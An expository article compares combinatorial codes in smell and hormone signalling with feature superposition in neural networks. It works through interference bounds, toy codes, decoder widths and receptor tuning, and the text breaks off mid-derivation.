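# Olfactory and hormonal codes as a guide to superposition in neural networks

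## Many signals in few channels in smell, hormones and neural networks

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into long lists of numbers and then turns those numbers into an output. Researchers have found signs that a network can keep track of more properties of its input than it has numbers to record them in. They call this superposition, because the properties share the numbers. Animals have a similar shortage of channels. A mouse has about a thousand types of smell receptor but meets many more kinds of molecule, and some of its hormones fit receptors that also accept other hormones. Biologists have measured these chemical codes for decades and know a good deal about how living systems handle overlapping signals, but whether any of this applies to neural networks is mostly untested.

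Suppose a nose has four types of receptor and must recognise six odorants, which are kinds of molecule that a nose can detect. Each odorant activates a different pair of receptors. Four receptors make six pairs, so each odorant on its own produces a unique pattern. If the odorant for receptors 1 and 2 is mixed at equal strength with the odorant for receptors 3 and 4, all four receptors respond equally. Mixing the odorant for 1 and 3 with the odorant for 2 and 4 produces the same response, so no later stage of processing can tell the two mixtures apart.

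The receptors in this example are channels, the limited units that carry a code, and the odorants are signals. There are m = 4 channels and d = 6 possible signals, and k is the number of signals present at once. The code works when k = 1 but fails for some mixtures when k = 2. Codes of this kind depend on the signals being sparse, meaning that k stays small compared with d.

### Smell

Odorants dissolve in the mucus of the nose and bind to receptors, which are proteins on the surface of sensory neurons. Most odours with names, such as coffee or rose, are mixtures of hundreds of odorants. Linda Buck and Richard Axel reported the receptor genes in rats in 1991, and genome sequencing later made it possible to count them. An adult fruit fly has about 50 types of receptor. Buck's Nobel lecture, *Unraveling the Sense of Smell* (2004), gives about 350 for humans and 1,000 for mice, while *Odor coding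 in the mammalian olfactory epithelium* (Kurian, Naressi and colleagues, 2021) gives about 400 and 1,100, with some 2,000 for elephants. The number of odorants people can distinguish is disputed. Buck's lecture gives 10,000 to 100,000, and even the low end is 25 times the larger count of human receptors.

Each mature sensory neuron in a mouse's nose uses one of about a thousand receptor genes, and neurons with the same receptor are scattered among neurons with other receptors. Every neuron sends a single fibre to the olfactory bulb at the front of the brain, where it ends in one glomerulus, a small ball of nerve connections. Thousands of neurons with the same receptor converge on only two to four of about 2,000 glomeruli, which are in nearly the same places in every mouse. The next cells in the pathway, the mitral cells, each take input from one glomerulus. The channel in smell is therefore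 the receptor type, and the thousands of neurons that carry it are copies whose pooled signal makes faint odorants easier to detect. The map in the bulb remains stable even though the body continually replaces these short-lived neurons.

Flies have much the same layout as mice, though their lineages split hundreds of millions of years ago. Fernández del Castillo, Pashakhanloo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent motifs of early olfactory processing are recapitulated by layer-wise efficient coding*, take this as a hint that the layout is good at transmitting information. The layout is not universal, since a single neuron in the mosquito *Aedes aegypti* can carry several receptor types.

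In 1999, Bettina Malnic, working in Buck's laboratory with Takaaki Sato and Junzo Hirono, found out how the receptors tell odorants apart. The team exposed single mouse neurons to one odorant at a time, using simple carbon chains four to nine atoms long from four chemical classes, including acids and alcohols. A fluorescent dye that tracks calcium inside the cell showed which odorants made each neuron respond. The team then isolated each responding neuron and identified the receptor gene it was using. Each neuron used only one, so the odorants that activated a neuron were also the ones that activated its receptor.

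Buck's lecture shows which odorants activated each of 14 neurons. A single receptor responded to several odorants, a single odorant activated several receptors, and different odorants activated different combinations. An acid and an alcohol that differed in a single chemical group always activated different combinations. This fits with how they smell to people, since the acids are rancid, sour or sweaty and the alcohols are herbal, woody or orange. Biologists call this a combinatorial code, because the set of active channels identifies the signal and no channel belongs to that signal alone. Buck calculated that if each odorant activated only three receptors out of a thousand, almost one billion codes would be possible. That figure counts every set of three receptors six times, once for each possible order. Counting each set once gives about 166 million codes, which is still far more than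 smell requires, at least when odorants arrive one at a time.

Fourteen neurons and a few families of related chemicals are a small sample. A later study by Nara and colleagues, which Kurian and colleagues describe as the most comprehensive of its kind, tested about 3,000 mouse neurons against 125 odorants. The vast majority of odorants again had their own combinations, though most of the neurons responded to only one odorant or a few related ones. Saito and colleagues reached the same conclusion by testing 93 odorants on 464 human and mouse receptors in cultured cells, according to *Olfactory Receptor Multigene Family in Vertebrates*. The principle is therefore well supported, but the details are less complete. Mainland, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Human olfactory receptor responses to odorants*, could find a published ligand, meaning a molecule known to bind the receptor, for only a tenth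 of the human receptor types.

The code also mixes an odorant's identity with its concentration. In Malnic's experiments, a higher concentration always activated additional receptors, so the same molecule activated different combinations at different concentrations. People notice this with skatole, which is present in both jasmine oil and feces. It smells of flowers when dilute and of feces when concentrated.

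### Hormones

Glands such as the thyroid and the adrenals release hormones into the bloodstream, which carries them to nearly every tissue. A hormone affects only its target cells, which have a receptor that binds it, either on their surface or inside. According to NIST, the US standards agency, hormones carry instructions to isolated tissues in every vertebrate. NIST also describes them as small molecules, which is true of adrenaline and cortisol but not of insulin and growth hormone, which are proteins.

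A gland cannot send a hormone through the blood to the liver and withhold it from the heart. Every cell that the blood reaches is exposed to much the same mixture of dozens of hormones, so any selectivity must come from the receiving cells. Adrenaline, for example, speeds up the heart, relaxes the muscle around the airways and makes the liver release sugar, all within a minute or so. The molecule is the same in all three places, so the different effects must come from which receptors the cells carry and what those receptors are connected to inside the cell. There are exceptions to the shared mixture. A short set of vessels carries hormones from the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, directly to the pituitary gland below it, and insulin passes through the liver before it reaches the rest of the body.

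The shortage of channels is harder to see in hormones than in smell. Many hormones have a receptor of their own, and some have several, so counting hormones and receptors does not show many signals sharing few channels. The sharing occurs at particular points. Cortisol, the stress hormone, also binds the receptor for aldosterone, which regulates salt, and many receptors, once active, raise or lower the same few messenger molecules inside the cell, among them cyclic AMP. Hormones are therefore a weaker parallel than smell for the way superposition fits many signals into few channels, but a better one for the way many separate readers each take the signals relevant to them from a common supply.

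Until recently, nobody had a body-wide chart of which cells could react to which hormones. The Hormone Cell Atlas, published in *Science* in May 2026, partly fills that gap. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, the atlas independently recovered textbook facts, which supports its new predictions, and its main use is to suggest where a hormone or drug might act, including sites the drug was not meant to affect. Such a prediction gives biologists a site to investigate but does not establish that the cell reacts.

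### Neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of units, or neurons. For any given input, each neuron computes one number, its activation. The activations of a layer with m neurons form a list of m numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in an m-dimensional activation space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, and the more strongly the feature is present, the further the arrow extends in that direction. This definition of a feature is loose, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three versions without firmly committing to any.

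Some neurons stand for a single feature, but this seems to be rare in large language models. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example from an earlier paper, a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

Superposition is the leading explanation. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for many more that are nearly at right angles. If a network uses these directions for features, each active feature makes some others look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues call this interference, and biologists would call it crosstalk. It does little harm when features are sparse, because two overlapping features are then rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues trained very small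 networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest, but when they were sparse, it stored more than two in overlapping directions. This showed that superposition can happen in a trained network, though Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of the result would generalise to real networks.

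Overlap alone is too weak a definition of superposition, because features could overlap so much that they can't be recovered. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore adopt a definition with two conditions in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Every feature in the set must have a direction that overlaps with that of at least one other, and a single decoder must be able to recover all of their values to within a stated error. A decoder is any procedure that estimates the signals from the channel responses. The definition deliberately does not refer to neurons, because neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several features, without superposition. For example, if two features lie along the two axes of a plane, with one neuron per axis, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, then both neurons respond to both features. There is still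 no superposition, because the directions remain at right angles and rotating them back recovers both features completely.

Overlap does not always come from a shortage of channels. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes features in a network as sets of neurons, much as biologists describe odorants as sets of receptors. In one of its examples, a network with 16 neurons in its first layer had only eight logical clauses to learn, so one neuron per clause would have been enough. The network still learned overlapping sets. A proposed explanation is that there are far more solutions with overlap than without, so training is more likely to reach one of them. Broadly tuned receptors could have arisen for a similar reason, so a resemblance between the two codes does not prove that the same pressure produced both.

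To get at features that no single neuron stands for, researchers train a second, smaller network on the activations of the first. This is a sparse autoencoder. It takes an activation vector h, computes from it a longer list z in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions weighted by the entries of z. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual training objective, which is to make

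‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

as small as possible on average, where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of z, and the number λ sets how heavily that sum counts, so that a larger λ pushes more entries to zero. The hope is that each entry of z corresponds to one feature. Often an entry does match something a person can name, a grammatical construction for instance. Shi and colleagues point to a reason for caution, though: sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests.

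### The two codes in one notation

Let f be the list of d feature values for one input, most of them zero. Let W be the sensing matrix, a table of how strongly each channel responds to each signal, with m rows and d columns. Shi and colleagues write the activation vector as

h = Wf

which says that every active feature adds its own column of W, scaled by its value.

For receptors, the list of signals is c, the concentrations of the d possible odorants, and each entry of W is the sensitivity of one receptor to one odorant. Fernández del Castillo and colleagues model the firing of sensory neurons as r = φ(EWc) plus noise, where E records which neuron carries which receptor. With one receptor per neuron, E does nothing except copy each receptor's response into many neurons. For the receptor types themselves it drops out, and without the noise what remains is

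r = φ(Wc)

Here φ is a saturating response curve that acts on each channel separately. Fernández del Castillo and colleagues use the Hill curve, φ(x) = xⁿ/(1 + xⁿ), which rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The exponent n sets its steepness. The best fit to measurements in fly larvae is n = 1.46, and the average in vertebrates is around 2.

Because the curve saturates, a strong odorant can mask a second one. With n = 1.46, an odorant that makes Wc equal to 1 in some channel drives that receptor to half its maximum. Adding a second odorant with the same effect raises the response to 0.73, not 1. At ten times those concentrations, adding the second odorant raises the response only from 0.97 to 0.99, a change that a little noise would hide. In h = Wf, both contributions add in full, however strong the first one is.

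In the toy nose with four receptors, W has four rows and six columns, and each column contains two ones. Each column is the combinatorial code of one odorant, which corresponds to the direction of one feature in a network. Each row is the tuning of one receptor, which responds to three of the six odorants. This corresponds to the list of features that affect one neuron.

The same equation can describe hormones if c holds their concentrations in the blood. One more step is then needed, because each target cell carries only some of the m receptor types and has access only to their responses. This extension is an analogy for comparison and is not based on a tested model. The table compares the parts.

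| Part | Smell | Hormones | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Odorant | Hormone | Feature |
| Channel | Receptor type | Receptor type | Dimension of activation space |
| Amounts of the signals | Concentrations c, never negative | Blood concentrations c, never negative | Feature values f |
| Sensing matrix W | Sensitivities, positive or zero in the model; measurable one pair at a time | Binding strengths; measurable | Feature directions, with positive and negative entries; unknown in most trained networks |
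| Response curve | Saturates in every channel | Saturates in every channel | None in h = Wf; a nonlinear step comes afterwards |
| Decoder | Later stages of the brain | Each target cell, separately | Later layers; for researchers, a sparse autoencoder |
| Many copies of one channel, then pooling | Sensory neurons and glomerulus | Many receptor molecules per cell; no glomerulus | No good match |
| Medium that keeps the signals separate before the channels | Air and mucus | Blood | No good match |
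| Freedom to rotate the channels | No good match | No good match | Possible in some layers |

The rows without a match reflect two differences between the biological codes and neural networks. First, molecules in air or blood stay distinct, so a chemist with a sample could identify each of them, and they become confusable only at the receptors. In a network layer, the features exist only in the sum h. Second, each receptor type is a physical thing, which gives its axis a meaning. In some layers of a network, one could rotate the whole activation space and adjust the weights that read it without changing what the network computes, even though each dimension would then respond to a different mixture. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for layers where the architecture rules this out, for instance because an activation function acts on each dimension separately. Comparisons between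 single receptors and single units make most sense in those layers.

Another doubt is whether the combinatorial code of smell counts as superposition. Biologists generally think that a receptor detects part of a molecule, such as a particular chemical group, so two odorants would share a receptor because they share that group. Olah (2023), in the short note *Distributed Representations*, distinguishes composition from superposition, both of which are called distributed representations. In composition, a red square activates a unit for red and a unit for square, and it shares the red unit with a red circle. In superposition, unrelated items share units to save space. A receptor for a chemical group looks like composition, while one that binds chemically unrelated odorants looks like superposition. Noses may well contain both, and the share of each affects how much they can teach us about networks.

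### How far the comparison has gone

Olah's coloured shapes come from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, who used them in 1989 to compare codes in which one neuron stands for one thing with codes that spread each thing over many neurons. The idea that networks spread things over many neurons by superposition is more recent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces its modern form to work by Arora and colleagues and by Goh on embeddings, the vectors that networks use for words and other items. It also connects the idea closely to compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of recovering a sparse list of signals from fewer measurements than signals. Elhage and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that superposition is closely related to compressed sensing and, in general terms, to the population codes of neuroscience, in which many neurons jointly represent one quantity.

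Bricken's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, treats sparse activity as a feature shared by brains and artificial networks. One chapter finds that adding noise to the training data makes a network's activity sparse, and that a network trained this way on images develops detectors like those in animal visual systems. Another chapter applies sparse autoencoders to a language model. Bricken notes that this method descends from research on how the brain represents images, and argues that the conditions that make superposition useful in artificial networks probably hold in brains too. If so, sparse autoencoders should work on brain recordings, though this was still a prediction at the time. The biology in the thesis mostly concerns vision and the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. Smell appears briefly, in a remark that the fly's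 mushroom body, which spreads odour signals over many rarely active neurons, has wiring like the cerebellum's.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, apply compressed sensing to network features. They argue that a trained network represents the hidden causes of its input as a linear mixture, the h = Wf of the notation above, and that sparse coding can undo the mixing if few enough causes are active at once. As an illustration, they added an image network's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and found the sum close to the activations for a picture of both. They also discuss population codes in the brain, but their examples are images and words, and they do not discuss receptors. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) is broader and less specific, suggesting that the ability to pack many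 features into few neurons may be fundamental to the success of networks "both biological and artificial".

*Olfactory-Inspired Sparse Combinatorial Coding for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (2026) presents a neural network layer modelled on olfactory receptors and glomeruli, for software that picks out names of people and places in text. The layer compresses descriptions of words into a smaller set of sparse, non-negative activations, and the paper calls this an abstract analogy. It also cites a more telling result from 2021, when Wang and colleagues trained a network to classify odours. The network developed an arrangement of receptors and glomeruli like the biological one, although nobody had built it in. This is evidence that the layout suits smelling, but it doesn't show whether a language model, which has no odours to sort, stores its features in a similar way.

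One search of a preprint server and one of the wider web, both in late 2026, found no work connecting hormone signalling with superposition. The searches were not exhaustive, and they may have missed relevant work that uses different terms, since endocrinologists write about crosstalk and specificity where network researchers write about interference and recovery.

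## How overlapping codes cause interference and when signals can still be recovered

Any later layer that uses a feature has to get its value out of h = Wf, a sum that also contains every other active feature. The simplest way is to choose a readout direction vᵢ for feature i and take its dot product with h. A neuron in the next layer does this before it applies its activation function. If ξ stands for noise and for anything else in h that the features do not account for, then h = Wf + ξ, and the readout splits into three parts:

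vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ)fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (vᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + vᵢ·ξ

Here wⱼ is column j of W, the direction of feature j. The first part is the signal, the sum is the interference and the last part is the noise. Each interference term is an overlap, vᵢ·wⱼ, times the value of another feature, so it is zero if either is zero. A code can therefore limit interference by keeping the overlaps small or by keeping few features active.

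The split assumes that features add up in h. Besides the elephant and the pink ball, Klindt and colleagues tested this on photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together. Across ten such examples, the image network's activations added up significantly better than a baseline, while the images' pixels did not. Ten examples from one network make the assumption plausible but do not show how generally it holds.

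Whether interference matters depends on how well the feature values can still be recovered. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as features overlapping while a single decoder can still recover them, and the survey by Shi and colleagues adopts this definition. The paper scores recovery of each feature by R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the feature's variance. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The paper calls superposition linear if a linear decoder, a fixed weighted sum of the channels plus a constant, reaches the required score, and nonlinear if only a nonlinear decoder does.

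### How much overlap is unavoidable

Suppose every feature direction has length 1. The table of all overlaps, WᵀW, then has d rows and d columns, with ones on the diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to d. At most m of them can be nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. The sum of their squares is smallest when all m are equal to d/m, which makes it d²/m. That sum also equals the sum of the squares of all entries in the table. Taking away the d ones on the diagonal leaves

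Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m)/m

There are d(d − 1) entries off the diagonal, and the largest square cannot be smaller than the average one. So at least one pair must satisfy

|wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((d − m)/(m(d − 1)))

This is the Welch bound, published in 1974. A code reaches it only if every pair overlaps by the same amount. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) states that this is possible only when d is at most m(m + 1)/2.

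In an example scaled to the human nose, m = 300 channels carry d = 10,000 signals. *A Robust Feedforward Model of the Olfactory System* gives 10,000 as the most commonly cited number of odorants that people can perceive. The most-overlapping pair of signal directions must then overlap by at least 0.057. This is a small overlap, but each direction can overlap with 9,999 others. Its squared overlaps with them add up to about 32 on average, compared with 1 for its overlap with itself, so if all the signals varied at once, the interference would be much stronger than any one signal.

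The same code works well when few signals are active. If ten signals of strength 1 are present and their overlaps have random signs, the interference on an absent signal is typically about √(10 × 0.0032) = 0.18. A readout that reports every signal above 0.5 would find nearly all of the ten but also report roughly 30 absent ones, because with so many absent signals, some will have unusually large interference. With three signals present, the typical interference drops to 0.1 and almost no absent signals are reported.

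The same readout looks much worse when measured by R². Shi and colleagues show that for independent features of equal variance, no linear decoder can capture more than m of the d directions in which the features vary. The average R² is therefore at most m/d, or 0.03 in this example, however sparse the features are. It is this low because R² includes thousands of small errors on absent signals, which a threshold would remove. Whether 300 channels can carry 10,000 signals linearly thus depends on whether a threshold is allowed after the linear step.

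Some evidence suggests that language models are close to these limits. Liu and colleagues trained toy networks in which every feature had a direction, and found that the squared overlaps shrank in proportion to 1/m, as the bound predicts when d is much larger than m. The networks' error shrank at the same rate. Four families of open language models also matched the prediction, but Shi and colleagues consider the mechanism behind that match unproven.

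### Two small codes worked in full

Most of what is known about how training chooses overlapping directions comes from the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. It reconstructs the feature values as

f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and b is a list of adjustable constants, the biases. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training makes the average of

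Σᵢ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²

as small as possible, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network reads each feature along the same direction that stores it, so vᵢ = wᵢ.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. Let each feature be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and store them in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder can read the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This is correct when neither feature is active and when exactly one is. When both are active, h is 0 and the decoder misses both. That happens with probability p², and the variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so

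R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.1 this is 0.89, and at p = 0.01 it is 0.99. The best linear decoder can reach only the squared correlation between f₁ and h, which is 1/2 for every p because f₁ and f₂ each contribute half of the variance of h. Sparsity does not help a linear decoder, because it gives a negative value for the first feature whenever the second is active.

Using the only dimension for one feature and treating the other as absent gives a total squared error of p. The shared code gives an error of 2p², which is lower whenever p is below 1/2. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size while varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The networks switched abruptly between dropping a feature and storing the two in opposite directions, at roughly the values that a calculation of the losses predicted.

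Three features in two dimensions can point 120 degrees apart. Every pair then overlaps by −1/2, which equals the Welch bound in magnitude. If only the first feature is active, with value t, the three readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU removes the negative ones, so recovery is exact at any strength. If the first two are both active with value t, the readouts are t/2, t/2 and −t. The decoder identifies the right features but halves their values. If all three are equally active, the directions cancel and h = 0, which is also what the network stores when nothing is active. No decoder can distinguish those two cases, even though the directions are as far apart as possible.

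The case with two active features is different because h still contains the information needed to recover them. Adding the same amount to all three features never changes h, so if at least one feature is known to be absent, only one nonnegative answer fits. A decoder can use this sparsity to find the answer, without any change to the code, by subtracting the smallest readout from all three and multiplying the results by 2/3. For the readouts t/2, t/2 and −t, this gives the correct values t, t and 0.

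Both small codes rely on negative interference, which a ReLU removes without loss when only one feature is active. Positive interference is harder to remove. Five features arranged as a regular pentagon in a plane each overlap with their neighbours by 0.31, so an active feature makes two others look present. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks use a slightly negative bias to push small positive readouts below zero, and longer feature directions to make up for what the bias takes from the active feature. This correction cannot be exact for every feature value. If the bias and lengths are set to just cancel the interference and reproduce a value of 1, a feature with value 0.5 comes out as 0.28.

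### The width each decoder needs

For larger codes, the usual question is how many channels are enough to recover any k active signals out of d. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) answers it for a decoder that is one fixed linear map. Every readout must be within a set error ε of the true value for every input with at most k active features, each between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, on the order of k² log d channels are enough. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features together add at most ε of interference to a readout. Random directions in m dimensions have overlaps this small once m is of order (k/ε)² log d.

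The harder half of their result is that no other choice of directions does much better. If the width m is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Counting these pairs shows that some feature has at least 2k others interfering with it, and at least k of those shift its readout the same way. An input that activates those k features produces an error larger than ε. So m must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(d/k), even if the readout directions differ from the storage directions.

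Adding a bias and a ReLU after the linear map does not lower this requirement. For the output to be positive exactly when a feature is present, the readout before the ReLU must already separate inputs with the feature from inputs without it by some threshold. The ReLU helped a lot in the two-feature code, but that code fails when both features are active. Such inputs are rare, so the code works well on average, but it cannot guarantee recovery for every input.

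If rare failures are acceptable, a linear readout needs far fewer channels. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, uses random directions and requires only that the readout succeed with high probability for a given set of k active features out of d. The interference terms then have random signs and mostly cancel, so their total grows like √k instead of k, and a width of order k log d is enough. For ten active features out of 10,000, an error below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 1,160 channels if there is no noise. For the same error, the random construction of Garg and colleagues needs about 18,400 channels to guarantee the readout for every input, with a 1% chance that the directions turn out badly. At this size, that guarantee takes more channels than giving each feature its own.

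A more powerful decoder can have both the guarantee and the small width. Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho showed this in 2006, in the work that founded compressed sensing. Their decoder picks the list f′ with the smallest sum of absolute values, Σ|f′ᵢ|, among all those that satisfy Wf′ = h. If the directions roughly preserve the length of every sparse combination, it recovers every list with at most k nonzero entries exactly, at a width of order k log(d/k). Random directions usually meet this condition, but those of the triangle code do not, since the three add up to zero.

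| Decoder | Requirement | Sufficient width, up to a constant | Value for d = 10,000, k = 10 | Value for d = 10,000, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Small error on every input | k² log d | 921 | 3,684 |
| One linear map, random directions | Small error on a typical input | k log d | 92 | 184 |
| Sparse optimization | Exact recovery on every input | k log(d/k) | 69 | 124 |

The values omit constants that differ from row to row, so they show only how the required number of channels grows. Doubling the number of active signals quadruples the first requirement and roughly doubles the others.

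A trained network only has to do well on average, which fits the results in *Emergent phases of superposition*. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy network with 10,000 equally important features and varied its width and the average number of active features. Narrow networks represented some features well and gave others vectors of almost zero length, even though the features were statistically alike. The number of represented features always exceeded the width and grew with it until every feature was represented. The width needed to represent them all scaled as k log(d/k), where k is the average number active. Sparse optimization has the same scaling, but this network's decoder was only a linear map followed by a ReLU. When some features were more frequent than others, the frequent ones got more space and the network had to be wider to represent every feature.

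The choice of decoder also affects what researchers can find inside a network. In the two-feature code, a linear probe never scores above 1/2, so a low score does not mean that a feature is absent. Vompa makes a related point about standard sparse autoencoders, which encode with a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity. If a language model recovers features by a more elaborate procedure spread over several layers, it could pack them more densely than such an autoencoder can separate. Transformers, the usual architecture of language models, can be constructed to run such procedures, but this does not show that trained ones do.

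Interference also counts as an error in these results, which is right when features occur independently. Prieto and colleagues trained a toy network on the presence or absence of 10,000 common words in Wikipedia passages. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, and the network gave them similar directions, so the presence of one helped it reconstruct the other. The same process arranged the twelve months in a circle, a pattern that researchers had already found in language models. Clusters of related words were distinct with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but returned when training penalised large weights. This arrangement makes unusual combinations harder to read, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas in July". Odorants also arrive in familiar groups, such as those that make up the smell of coffee, so receptor codes might benefit in the same way.

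### Codes without negative entries

In the usual model of smell, an odorant can only add to a receptor's response, so no entry of the sensing matrix is negative. The overlap between two odorants is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if no receptor responds to both. This rules out both small codes. With one receptor, two odorants differ only in how strongly they activate it, so a weak dose of one can match a strong dose of the other. With two receptors and three odorants, all three directions lie within a right angle, and the middle one is always a mixture of the outer two, so one odorant alone can produce exactly the same response as a blend of the others. One advantage of a nonnegative code is that signals cannot cancel, so a mixture never produces the same response as clean air. In the triangle code, three equally strong signals together give the same result as no signal.

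Zavatone-Veth, Masset and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Circuits for Fast Poisson Compressed Sensing in the Olfactory Bulb*, point out that ideal columns would be as close to perpendicular as possible, but that biophysics and evolutionary history dictate what receptors can bind. They therefore draw each entry of their matrix independently from a Gamma distribution with shape 0.37 and scale 0.36, fitted to recordings from mice. A Gamma distribution produces only positive numbers, and with this shape most are small and a few are large. For independent entries x, the cosine of the angle between two long columns is close to the squared mean of x divided by the mean of x². With shape a, that ratio is

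a²/(a² + a) = a/(1 + a) = 0.37/1.37 = 0.27

whatever the scale. This is nearly five times the Welch bound for 300 channels and 10,000 signals, and it is the overlap of an average pair, not the worst one. The overlaps also all have the same sign, so they accumulate. If ten odorants are present at equal strength and each readout uses the odorant's own column, scaled to length 1, an absent odorant reads about 2.7 and a present one about 3.4. Real receptors will differ somewhat from this estimate, because their entries are not independent. Chemically similar odorants, for instance, tend to activate the same receptors.

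Less overlap seems to help in simulations of smell. In *Simultaneous detection and estimation in olfactory sensing*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of random matrix in a model of the olfactory bulb. The model detected the fewest odorants at once with dense Gamma entries, more when many of those entries were set to zero, and the most when the rest were also replaced with ones. Jiang and colleagues think smaller overlaps probably explain why the sparse matrices did better. This fits the benefit of adding zeros, since keeping only a fraction q of the Gamma entries lowers the average cosine from 0.27 to 0.27q. It fits the benefit of switching to ones less well, at least if both sparse matrices have the same fraction of zeros, because a matrix of zeros and ones then has a higher average cosine, q. Something other than average overlap, perhaps the very weak sensitivities in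 the Gamma matrix, must account for part of the difference.

Most of the positive overlap comes from a component that all the columns share, and a decoder can remove it by subtracting the average response of all channels from each channel's response. In the toy nose from earlier, with four receptors and six odorants that each activate two of them, this turns the column (1, 1, 0, 0) into (½, ½, −½, −½) and the column (0, 0, 1, 1) into its opposite. The six columns form three opposite pairs, each at right angles to the other two, so the result is three copies of the two-feature code.

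Suppose a mixture contains the odorant for receptors 1 and 2 and the odorant for receptors 1 and 3. The four receptors respond with 2, 1, 1 and 0. If each odorant's readout adds the responses of its two receptors, the two odorants present score 3, two of the absent ones score 2 and the other two score 1. After subtraction, the responses are 1, 0, 0 and −1. Reading them with the new columns gives 1 for each odorant present and 0, 0, −1 and −1 for the absent ones. A ReLU then sets the negative scores to zero, which makes the answer exact. Mixtures that activate all four receptors equally still can't be recovered, because subtraction leaves zero in every channel.

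For the Gamma matrix, subtracting the average response lowers the average cosine between columns from 0.27 to about zero, with a typical size of 1/√300, or 0.058. That is almost equal to the Welch bound, though the worst of 50 million pairs of random columns will still overlap by 0.3 or more. The subtraction removes one of the 300 dimensions, the one that carries the total response. A circuit could subtract the average through inhibition proportional to total activity, or through readout weights that are both positive and negative and add up to zero. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that feature directions can all be nearly parallel and still be readable by a linear map of about the same width, as long as each readout direction avoids the part the features share.

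Subtracting the average activity does not remove its noise. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues model the firing of sensory neurons as a Poisson process, in which the variance equals the mean, so even activity that carries no information about which odorants are present adds noise. A nonnegative code with a lot of shared activity is therefore worse than one would expect from its overlaps after subtraction.

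Receptors may also produce negative entries more directly. *Glomerulus-Specific Inhomogeneity of the Basal Activity Map in the Olfactory Bulb* notes that sensory neurons fire even without an odorant. If an odorant reduces the firing of some neurons below this resting rate, its column has negative entries when responses are measured as changes from rest. A firing rate cannot fall below zero, so a low resting rate limits how negative these entries can be.

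Many network layers can take both positive and negative values, so they don't need to cancel a shared positive component. But the outputs of a ReLU cannot be negative, so features in the layer right after one may share such a component, much as receptor responses do. If the similarity holds, the weights that read features from that layer should largely cancel it, for instance by summing to nearly zero. This is a hypothesis based on receptors, not a measured result. It could fail where only a few neurons are active at a time, because the shared component would then be too small to matter.

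## Broadly tuned receptors and receptors dedicated to one signal

The limits on overlap apply to every sensing matrix, whichever signals are common. But an animal encounters some odorants every day and others almost never, so the best matrix also depends on the animal's surroundings. Researchers usually compare matrices by mutual information, the number of bits by which the receptor responses reduce uncertainty about the mixture. High mutual information does not guarantee recovery, because a code can carry many bits about a mixture without letting any decoder identify the odorants in it.

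### How broad a receptor should be

Zwicker, Murugan and Brenner (2016), in *Receptor arrays optimized for natural odor statistics*, worked with receptors that are either on or off. Each receptor adds up its inputs, as in Wc, and turns on when the sum reaches 1. The model has no noise, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the response patterns,

I = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a)

where P(a) is the frequency of pattern a. With m receptors, the most it can reach is m bits, when all 2ᵐ patterns are equally frequent. Every receptor must then be on for half of all odours, and no two receptors may be correlated. In an example with 8 receptors and 16 odorants, each present a quarter of the time, a random matrix carried 6.15 bits and an optimised one 7.83.

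These conditions determine how broadly a receptor should respond. Suppose it responds to a random fraction q of all odorants, and an odour contains k of them on average. The receptor stays off only if none of its odorants is present, which has a probability of about e^(−qk). Setting this to one half gives

q ≈ ln 2 / k

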